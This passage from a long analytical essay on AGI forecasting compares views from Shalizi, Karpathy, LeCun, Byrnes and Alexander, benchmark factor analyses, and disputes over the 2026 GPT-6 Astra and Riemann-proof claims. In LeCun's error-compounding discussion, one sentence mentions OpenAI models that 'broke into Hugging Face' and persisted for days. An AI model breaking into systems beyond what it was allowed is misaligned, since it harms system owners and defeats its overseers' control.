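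Farrell and Shalizi say they aren't trying to predict the future, but they make one "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy run with language models will be harder to control than either critics fear or supporters hope. Nobody can tell exactly which information a model discards, so it is hard to steer the results or correct for the loss. The bet has no date or measure, so forecasters would have to add both. They could ask, for example, whether agencies that adopt AI depart from ministers' written policies more or less often over the next five years.

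### Agents and new discoveries

The comparison with a library seems to fit least well when a model takes actions. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the industry, calls the "agentic turn" a harder challenge for anyone who thinks critically about language models. Companies now sell agents as systems that build things by writing software and carrying out many steps across different programs.

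Shalizi argued in April 2025 that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He denied that models reason, plan or have goals, and compared fear of them to nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

This explains where an agent's text comes from, but other software can carry out that text as commands, transferring money or breaking into a computer whether or not the model wants anything. That possibility is compatible with the social technology view, since Farrell and Shalizi describe markets and bureaucracies as destroying older ways of life without having intentions. But if they accept it, they can't also treat the absence of a mind as a reason not to worry.

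Their 2026 essay also argues, citing work by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, that language models tend to become "hot messes" as they continue to reason, and that making them larger won't easily fix this. If they are right, agents should remain unreliable on long tasks. METR's time horizon is one way to test that prediction.

New discoveries pose a different difficulty for the cultural technology view. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses the view alongside the best-known move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing this move, "Move 37", at one in 10,000, and the move came from games the program had played against itself. AlphaGo wasn't a language model, so Farrell and his co-authors could reply that their argument doesn't cover it. It is harder to say the same of the language models that produced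 new mathematics in 2026.

The 2025 paper partly answers this, because it predicted that large models would find patterns across human knowledge that no single person could see. A new proof, for example, might combine methods from two fields whose specialists never read each other's work. But human mathematicians also build on existing methods. If every machine discovery counts as rearranging existing human knowledge, no result could show that a model had gone beyond it.

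Shalizi gives a better reply in a footnote to his essay, where he points out that developers needn't reproduce the patterns of the training text. They can push a model towards different ones, and he calls the possibilities huge. A model rewarded for correct proofs would record both what people wrote and what worked. This allows for discovery, but it also weakens the claim that large models only give people access to what others already know.

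Farrell and Shalizi's argument about government would hold even if they are wrong about agents and discovery. In the 1930s, US officials who ran public works had to balance immediate help for the unemployed against spending that might revive the economy. With more intelligence, they could have better predicted the consequences of each choice, but they would still have had to decide how much each goal mattered. Farrell and Shalizi expect such political choices to remain after AGI, and they expect AGI to have blind spots. But human officials have them too, and even if the choices stayed the same, an AI system far more capable than a government's staff could change who makes them.

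## Generative AI as a different kind of intelligence

Other researchers also deny that a large model is an unfinished version of a human mind, but they think it has some intelligence of its own, or expect a different kind of machine to be intelligent. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks language models came about so differently from people that human level is a poor measure for them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and three co-authors think generality is the wrong goal. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks AGI would be a real threshold but that language models will never reach it.

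Byrnes's claim matters most for forecasting because, if AGI will come from a design nobody has found yet, progress in language models gives little direct evidence of when it will arrive. If the problem is just that human level is a bad yardstick, forecasters can pick a better one and keep extrapolating.

### Animals and ghosts

A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in the skill rather than leaving it to be learned by trial and error. But a language model starts out as random numbers and learns by imitating what people have put on the internet. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers are therefore "building ghosts or spirits", purely digital things that mimic people.

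According to Karpathy, learning to predict the next word gives a model knowledge and, separately, procedures for recognising and continuing patterns, including patterns that first appear in a prompt. He thinks the procedures are the intelligent part. Too much knowledge may hold a model back, because it relies on what it has memorised and does badly at anything unlike the material on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core".

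Patel calculated that Llama 3 stores far less about each token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text than about each token of a prompt. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can store only about 0.07 bits for each one. While it reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. People turn some of their working memory into lasting knowledge, but an ordinary chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation.

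Karpathy set out the contrast in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). In a passage quoted in the blog post *speaking with ghosts*, he says that developers might gradually make ghosts more like animals, or that the two might stay different for good, as planes and birds have. Nobody can name the year when planes reached bird level, because they soon beat birds at speed and carrying weight but still can't land on a twig.

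A forecaster who accepts this would predict each ability separately. We can usually assume that a person who proves theorems can also book a train ticket, but that assumption is based on experience with people and may fail for an AI. Karpathy still makes some comparisons with people, such as asking when an employer would choose an AI agent over an employee or intern. In October 2025, he thought the remaining problems would take about a decade to solve, which he called an intuition from some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

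Four months later, Willison quoted him saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His estimate of a decade was for an agent that could do an employee's whole job, so this doesn't refute it. But programmers who planned around "a decade" would have found their plans outdated within months, which shows how little an overall date helps in predicting progress on a particular kind of work.

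Karpathy grants that a model becomes intelligent in training, but Emily Bender sees chatbots only as word predictors, with no intelligence to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view is closer to Karpathy's. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, she contrasted the AI industry's idea of intelligence, a machine pursuing goals without a body, with the view of many scientists who study people and animals that intelligence is tied to bodies and social life. Unlike LeCun and Byrnes, she questioned the concept of AGI rather than proposing another target or design.

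### Specialists that learn quickly

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that people aren't general either. We see, walk and plan well because our ancestors needed to, and we rarely notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

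Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that people who make this argument confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis thinks a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

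Suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. It has to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them, but almost all of them are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. We can conclude from this count that people can't master every possible task, but we can conclude very little about the tasks anyone wants done.

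The paper's main theoretical argument has the same weakness. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best across all possible problems, but useful problems have a lot in common. Law and medicine both require grammar, arithmetic and causal reasoning, so a system that learns these once can do well in both.

Goldfeder and colleagues have better evidence from practice. Training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because its developers built it for that job. They don't expect the best system for predicting protein shapes to also be the best at folding laundry. But they allow that one large model might divide itself into specialised parts and send each question to the right part. A buyer would then get a single system that could do both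 jobs, and a forecaster would have to call it general.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a proposed alternative to AGI, can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. It doesn't need to have these skills already, because it would be measured by how fast it learns new ones. This is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, except that SAI is deliberately not called general and doesn't use human performance as the benchmark.

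Forecasters could usefully follow this proposal by tracking, over time, how much practice systems need to become expert at jobs their developers hadn't prepared them for. But SAI has much the same problems as AGI as a milestone with a date. The paper defines SAI in one place by *any* task people can do and in another by anything *important* they can do, and it leaves others to decide which tasks are useful. SAI also wouldn't come sooner than AGI, because a system that could learn to beat people at everything would soon meet most definitions of AGI.

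LeCun and his co-authors think such a system will probably need a world model, an internal simulation for testing actions before taking them. A self-driving car approaching a cyclist, for example, needs to predict where she will be in two seconds but can ignore the leaves moving behind her. They therefore favour systems that predict a compact summary of a scene over those that predict every pixel or the next word.

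They also argue that a language model's errors build up as its output gets longer. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun put this as a formula. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps are all correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model made a mistake on 1% of steps and never noticed and fixed it, the model would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. But a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face kept going for days, presumably because a failed step didn't end the attack.

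LeCun's side has a stronger case on the physical world. In tests published in 2026, models still often failed to recognize that one household object could substitute for another, which a good simulation of the objects should reveal.

### AGI from another design

Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), counts a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without human help. Current AI can't do this. He compares it to a human race that could do parts of running a company but needed angels to keep stepping in and assigning the next task. He doesn't think more training or better tools will ever enable language models to work without this kind of help.

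Byrnes does think some machine will manage without them, because people do. The cortex, the outer part of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning procedure. Genes have to encode that procedure, so it can't be very complicated. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Yet people have invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's basic design.

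This is where Byrnes and Karpathy really differ. Karpathy thinks evolution gives animals a lot of built-in ability, and since nobody knows how to rerun evolution, training AI to imitate internet data is the practical substitute. When Patel objected that human DNA is too small to hold much knowledge and must mostly hold a way of acquiring it, Karpathy agreed that genes encode some learning procedures. That supports Byrnes's view, since researchers might find a learning procedure without repeating evolution, but it doesn't show that the procedure is simple enough for a small team to find.

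Richard Sutton also wants AI to learn from experience. He helped pioneer reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. As Patel describes Sutton's view, an animal is thrown into the world with no language or labels and has to make sense of it, so an AGI should be able to look at a computer screen and work out what is going on. Karpathy replied that a single procedure that learned everything this way would be wonderful, but he isn't sure it exists. He doubts that even animals learn this way, because they inherit so much.

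Byrnes thinks the training signal explains why the two kinds of AI would develop so differently. Imitation gives a model impressive abilities early, but he thinks those abilities stop at what people already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one of their own, which a language model trained on text without any grammar would never do.

A brain-like system would begin knowing almost nothing, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond that. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look useless for years and then overtake people very soon after it first does anything impressive.

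His estimates are extreme. He guesses that developers could train a human-level system on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. Once the design was clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. He reads the *AI 2027* scenario as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress.

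If Byrnes is right, forecasters will get no warning from the figures they watch, such as METR's time horizon or the money spent on data centres. The important design would be a toy model in a paper few people had read. Its developers would have little reason to sell an early version, since they wouldn't need the money for chips and could use the time to improve it. Byrnes says AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, but adds, in effect, that nobody knows.

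These numbers rest on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he admits that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, though he offers some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be short and elegant. If the proof published in November 2026 holds up, it supports his view in one way, because a problem that had been open for more than 150 years was solved suddenly. But a language model helped produce the proof, which makes it harder to accept his prediction that language models will be ordinary research tools in the search for a new design, no more important than a good search engine.

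### Can a language model go on learning?

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring skills and concepts after training ends. Karpathy listed it among the things agents lacked in 2025, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports a growing sense that it is one of the largest gaps between people and AI. Byrnes thinks language models can't have it in any deep sense.

In the discussion of his 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text from which they have removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Then they put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, however long it reasons. A student with the same books would succeed after some weeks or months, because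 her brain changes as she studies and page 200 gradually starts to make sense.

Byrnes's technical reason is that a model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, each building on the ones below. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If a chain of new ideas is too long for the number of layers, the model can't work through it in one pass. On the next token, it starts again at the first layer with the same weights. It can write notes, but Byrnes says they only give it more textbook to read.

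The commenter who pressed him hardest replied that notes do get around the limit. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to a million steps of thinking, although it has to compress what it has learned into one token each time it returns to the bottom layer. With enough practice, a model might learn to write explanations that its own lower layers can absorb quickly, and to try another explanation when one fails. The commenter accepted that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient.

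Nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had run the experiment, which would be expensive because linear algebra turns up all over science and computing. Until someone runs it, the argument about layers shows a real difficulty but doesn't prove that it can't be overcome.

Another way around the problem is to change the model's weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the model can later do the task without the demonstration. A commenter on Byrnes's post points to work by the Japanese company Sakana, which trained a second network to turn a document into a small update to a model's weights almost instantly. Byrnes calls these ideas cool but doesn't count them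 as real continual learning, by which he means building new bodies of concepts, each on top of the last.

Employers may not care about that distinction. A new accountant has to learn the firm's software and which clients pay late, and written notes could cover much of this. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. It reports that newer models are better at identifying when a note is relevant. Claude ignored an irrelevant note that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept mentioning.

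People at Anthropic have been more optimistic still. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei said the problem may be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Like most predictions about AGI, this one needs resolution criteria, because a firm that wants its agent to remember a client might accept better notes as a solution, while Byrnes would not.

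Models also need far more data than people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million by the age of 20, and Llama 3's training text was tens of thousands of times longer. If evolution counts as training, as Karpathy suggests, the comparison is unfair to the model. Models also need far fewer examples to learn from a prompt than they do in training, as GPT-5's results on Gopnik's puzzles showed. The gap therefore seems largest for knowledge that has to be stored in the weights, which is also where continual learning is weakest.

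These missing abilities may also affect how quickly firms adopt AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls appeals to slow diffusion a "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do most jobs. Byrnes makes a similar point by noting that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without any research to adapt the human brain to it. An AI that learned like that would remove much of the work of fitting a model to each firm, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow, though it would still have to wait for clinical trials.

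The commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that automating AI research requires learning as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs. But the agents in the August 2026 test of AI research still lacked something beyond engineering skill. If better training supplies it, language models could speed up AI research without ever becoming AGI in Byrnes's sense, and forecasters could still use today's trends to predict the speedup.

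### Dating a design that nobody has found

Many people who think AGI needs a new design conclude that it must be far away. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came a years ago, the version of the rule that fits his figures puts the chance of another within t years at

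t / (a + t)

The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. That gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He notes that people who expect language models to reach AGI on their own give similar dates.

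The answer depends a lot on how large an advance AGI needs. If it needs one the size of the 2024 reasoning models, the same formula gives a 25% chance within eight months. If it needs one as fundamental as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s, the chance takes more than 20 years to reach 25%. The next big advance might also not address what language models lack. So the rule is useful for showing that a new design needn't be far off, but not for predicting when it will arrive.

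Alexander also thinks trends in language models may remain the best guide to AI progress even if language models never become AGI. AI companies have little reason to risk switching to a new design while more computing still improves the old one. If more computing stopped helping, they would try alternatives researchers had already proposed, with enormous amounts of computing ready for whichever worked. He expects progress would then resume where language models had stalled, at about the same rate.

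Byrnes would accept that a new design could come soon, but not that it would continue the old curve. Learning methods differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computing, and he expects the next one to need far less computing. The history Alexander relies on can't rule this out, because it consists mostly of methods that needed more computing than those they replaced. A small system that learned an unfamiliar job from scratch, and did it better than the largest language models, would be strong evidence for Byrnes. If a language model built his billion-dollar company without help, he would have been wrong about language models.

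## Whether the definitions of AGI are met together

A forecaster's choice of AGI definition would matter less if AI ability were a single quantity, because a system that met one definition would probably be close to meeting the others. Helen Toner wants to retire the term because she thinks AI's abilities are too uneven to be treated as a single quantity. Her view seems to conflict with studies of model scores across many benchmarks, which mostly find that a model good at one is good at the rest.

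### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a common factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers now apply his method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They look for the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

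One such average captures most of it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores from July 2026 on twelve benchmarks, which ranged from science questions to simulated paid work. They covered 96 versions of recent models, including some models at several settings. The first factor accounted for 79.4% of the variance. A simple formula gives nearly the same answer. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r (0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step), the first factor's share is

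(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The average correlation between Zhu's twelve benchmarks was 0.79, which gives 81%.

Other studies also find that the factor is large, but they differ on how much of the variance in models' scores it explains. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports 66% across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first factor explains only about half. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives 40–60% as the typical figure for people.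 By this measure, models' abilities are correlated at least as strongly as people's are.

Zhu also asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that academic tests miss. If they did, AI might meet a cognitive definition of AGI long before an economic one. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average score on the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%. So the models that do best on academic tests are mostly the ones that do best at simulated office work. But the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, so the predictions may have relied partly on other work tests. Real office work could also expose weaknesses that none of these tests measure.

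### What a strong factor can hide

Benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

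Even if abilities were perfectly correlated, their levels could be far apart. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and four models in a row score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on a mathematics test, and 5%, 6%, 7% and 8% on a memory test. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variance. But if both trends continue, the company's models will reach 90% in mathematics after one more year and 90% in memory after 82. Statisticians put all the tests on the same scale before they look for factors, which removes the differences in level that matter for a threshold.

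The analysis misses any ability that every model lacks, because if all the models score zero, there are no differences between them to explain. The result also depends on the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes its 75% factor partly to flawed benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

If all the definitions of AGI depended on a single underlying ability, AI would meet them in a fixed order, but could still meet them years apart. If two definitions are d points apart on a scale of that ability, and AI gains v points a year, it will meet the second d/v years after the first. With 20 points between them and progress of ten points a year, the gap is two years. AI would meet the definitions at about the same time only if they were about equally demanding.

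A factor can also summarise scores without causing them, as a price index summarises prices. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark results. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models get better at everything because customers want every ability and developers pay to improve each one. In that world, an ability that few customers ask for could lag for years.

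Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in the scores, which it calls "Claudiness". In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude models were good at long tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits the company's focus on coding. A year later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have started to invest in mathematics, or Claude may have become better in general, but we can't tell which from the proof alone.

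The first factor may also be weakening. On four older benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. The later group contained four models, so this is weak evidence at most. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, roughly corresponding to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, in the scores of an earlier generation of models.

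### Ten abilities and one zero

A definition that scores each ability separately can show gaps that a single factor hides. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and adapts the tests psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

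| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

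The total score more than doubled in under two and a half years, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. The tests for that ability include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Karpathy and Byrnes describe a similar ability as missing from AI and call it continual learning.

A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029. But memory storage contributed nothing to the rise, so the line is no reason to expect the gap in memory storage to close by then. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals as examples.

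Suppose a later model scores 99% on nine of the abilities and zero on storing memories. Its average is

(9 × 99% + 0%) / 10 = 89.1%

This model is AGI if the definition requires an average score of 85%, but not if it requires at least 50% on every ability. Under the second definition, further progress on the nine abilities other than memory can't make it AGI. A third definition could use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The model's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero for memory, but a memory score of just 1% would raise it to about 63%.

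Aguilera Briones points out that the theory of human intelligence doesn't specify how to weight the abilities or combine the scores, so anyone adapting it for AI has to choose. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to require all 100 points, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. A headline score of 57% obscures this because it looks like an average.

The better rule depends on the use. A firm that wants letters translated one at a time doesn't need a system with long-term memory and might reasonably use the average score, but the weakest ability matters more when replacing an accountant, because the system has to remember its clients. The argument that AGI will replace whole workers therefore depends on something like the stricter rule. Even a score of 100 wouldn't guarantee that AI could do those jobs, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test abilities that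 educated people commonly have and leave out the specialist skills that employers pay for.

### Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date AGI to "about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) noted that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips used to train Astra, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre.

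Huang gave no way to check the claim. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, complained of "no evidence and no definitions". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

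*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which asks a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Other proposals include the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the Employment Test, in which it has to do the jobs people are paid for. The society concludes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI and haven't tested Astra on some of the abilities they have proposed as part of AGI.

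The results OpenAI did publish vary widely. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages alone don't show that Astra is worse at office work than at mathematics, because the tests differ in difficulty, and a model that scores 41% on a very hard test can still beat most people. Researchers need human scores on the same tasks to find the gaps that matter for AGI.

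Some of the evidence people cited for AGI also came from a different system. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more powerful internal model had produced the argument, and Astra only helped formalise and check it. A claim that AGI has arrived is about one system, so combining the best results from several systems doesn't support it.

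Even a single critic, Marcus, has used two standards for AGI. He co-authored the ten-ability definition, but in his reply to Huang he referred to a different test, which he had devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. That test has ten very different tasks and counts success at eight as strong evidence of generality, so a system can fail two completely and still pass. The ten-ability definition allows no complete failures.

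Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His standard is close to ARC Prize's practical test for AGI, under which one good counterexample is enough to reject a claim that a system is AGI.

### One model, two scores

Brockman relied partly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video-game-like puzzles without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and learn how things behave. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day of the launch, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

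The difference came from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions so the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI designed those features for its own models.

With OpenAI's features, Astra finished the games and also learned them efficiently. ARC Prize had asked about 500 members of the public to play, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels. This is relevant to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, because the number of moves measures how much practice a player needed with an unfamiliar game.

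It isn't obvious which score should count as Astra's. A person playing the same games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next and doesn't have to rely on notes, which favours the 99.9% score. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles with the standard harness, where it has to decide for itself what is worth remembering, and Astra fell well short of that. If a forecasting question had asked whether a model would reach 95%, the answer would have been yes with one harness and no with the other, so the question would have needed to name one.

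ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's puzzles have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of what people do. On the same day, Astra surpassed people on a test of efficient learning, fell short on the standard version of that test, and had no published result for remembering what a user tells it, such as a grocery list.

### A proof and a driving test

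The unevenness became harder to ignore when Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* warned that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in a file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which reviewers had to check as well.

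The Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a large shared library of Lean mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof in about a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the proof through several independent checkers, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability.

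The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its prize, whose rules it says date from "a pre-AI era". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to study.

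Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting, and he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, though Claude seems to have done much of the hardest work.

Elon Musk said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still couldn't drive a car everywhere a person can, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. He added that robots couldn't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. NDTV (2026) quotes one user who objected that a 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to the first driving lesson, and another who pointed out that driverless taxis already carry passengers and argued that they drive better than people.

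The first objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why a model that has read much of the internet and watched a great deal of video still lacks whatever those 17 years provide. The second is a weaker defence of Musk because the abilities exist in different systems, as with OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. A driverless taxi runs on a specialised system that can't prove theorems, and Claude can't simply take over from it.

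LeCun's examples are serious objections to a definition of AGI that covers any task people can do, and to an economic definition that includes physical work. They matter less for the ten-ability definition, which leaves out movement and touch. That definition also fails to measure some strengths. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Claude could not score higher than GPT-5 there even by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

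The scale has a similar problem with writing. GPT-5 also got full marks for reading and writing, but Mowshowitz wrote in the same newsletter, in late November 2026, that AI remained remarkably bad at writing. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had asked the models to continue a detective novel and found it very hard to get good prose from them. He also quoted Dan Hendrycks, who called Google's newest model great at writing. The score and the complaint could both be right, because a model can write as clearly as an educated adult and still be a poor novelist.

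### If AI has already crossed the line

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. They reasoned that general intelligence can't require perfection or skill at everything, because no person has either. By their standard, AI had reached AGI at least seven months before Astra, though nobody could say exactly when.

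The stock market didn't react either. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) covered Huang's announcement three days after he made it, under the headline that the market "doesn't care". This is weak evidence, because share prices already reflect what investors expect, and investors had known about Astra since its launch. They may also have doubted that Huang was right.

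If Chen and his colleagues are right, AGI by their definition was a poor threshold, since AI passed it without any visible break. More demanding definitions may still be useful. A system that could learn a job and remember it for years would have an ability that matters a great deal for replacing workers and that no model available in February 2026 had clearly shown.

Supporters of the threshold view could reply, much as Narayanan says of today's models, that the effects have not had time to appear. Researchers could test this by following firms that keep using the same model for several years. If the firms gradually give the model more of their work, slow adoption explains the delay. If they hand over more only when a new model can remember what they taught it, the earlier definition left out an ability they needed.

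## How much the definition changes the forecast

Forecasts for two definitions of AGI should differ if AI will meet them in different years. But in the largest surveys of AI researchers, forecasts also differ by decades when questions describe almost the same event in different words.

### Every task and every occupation

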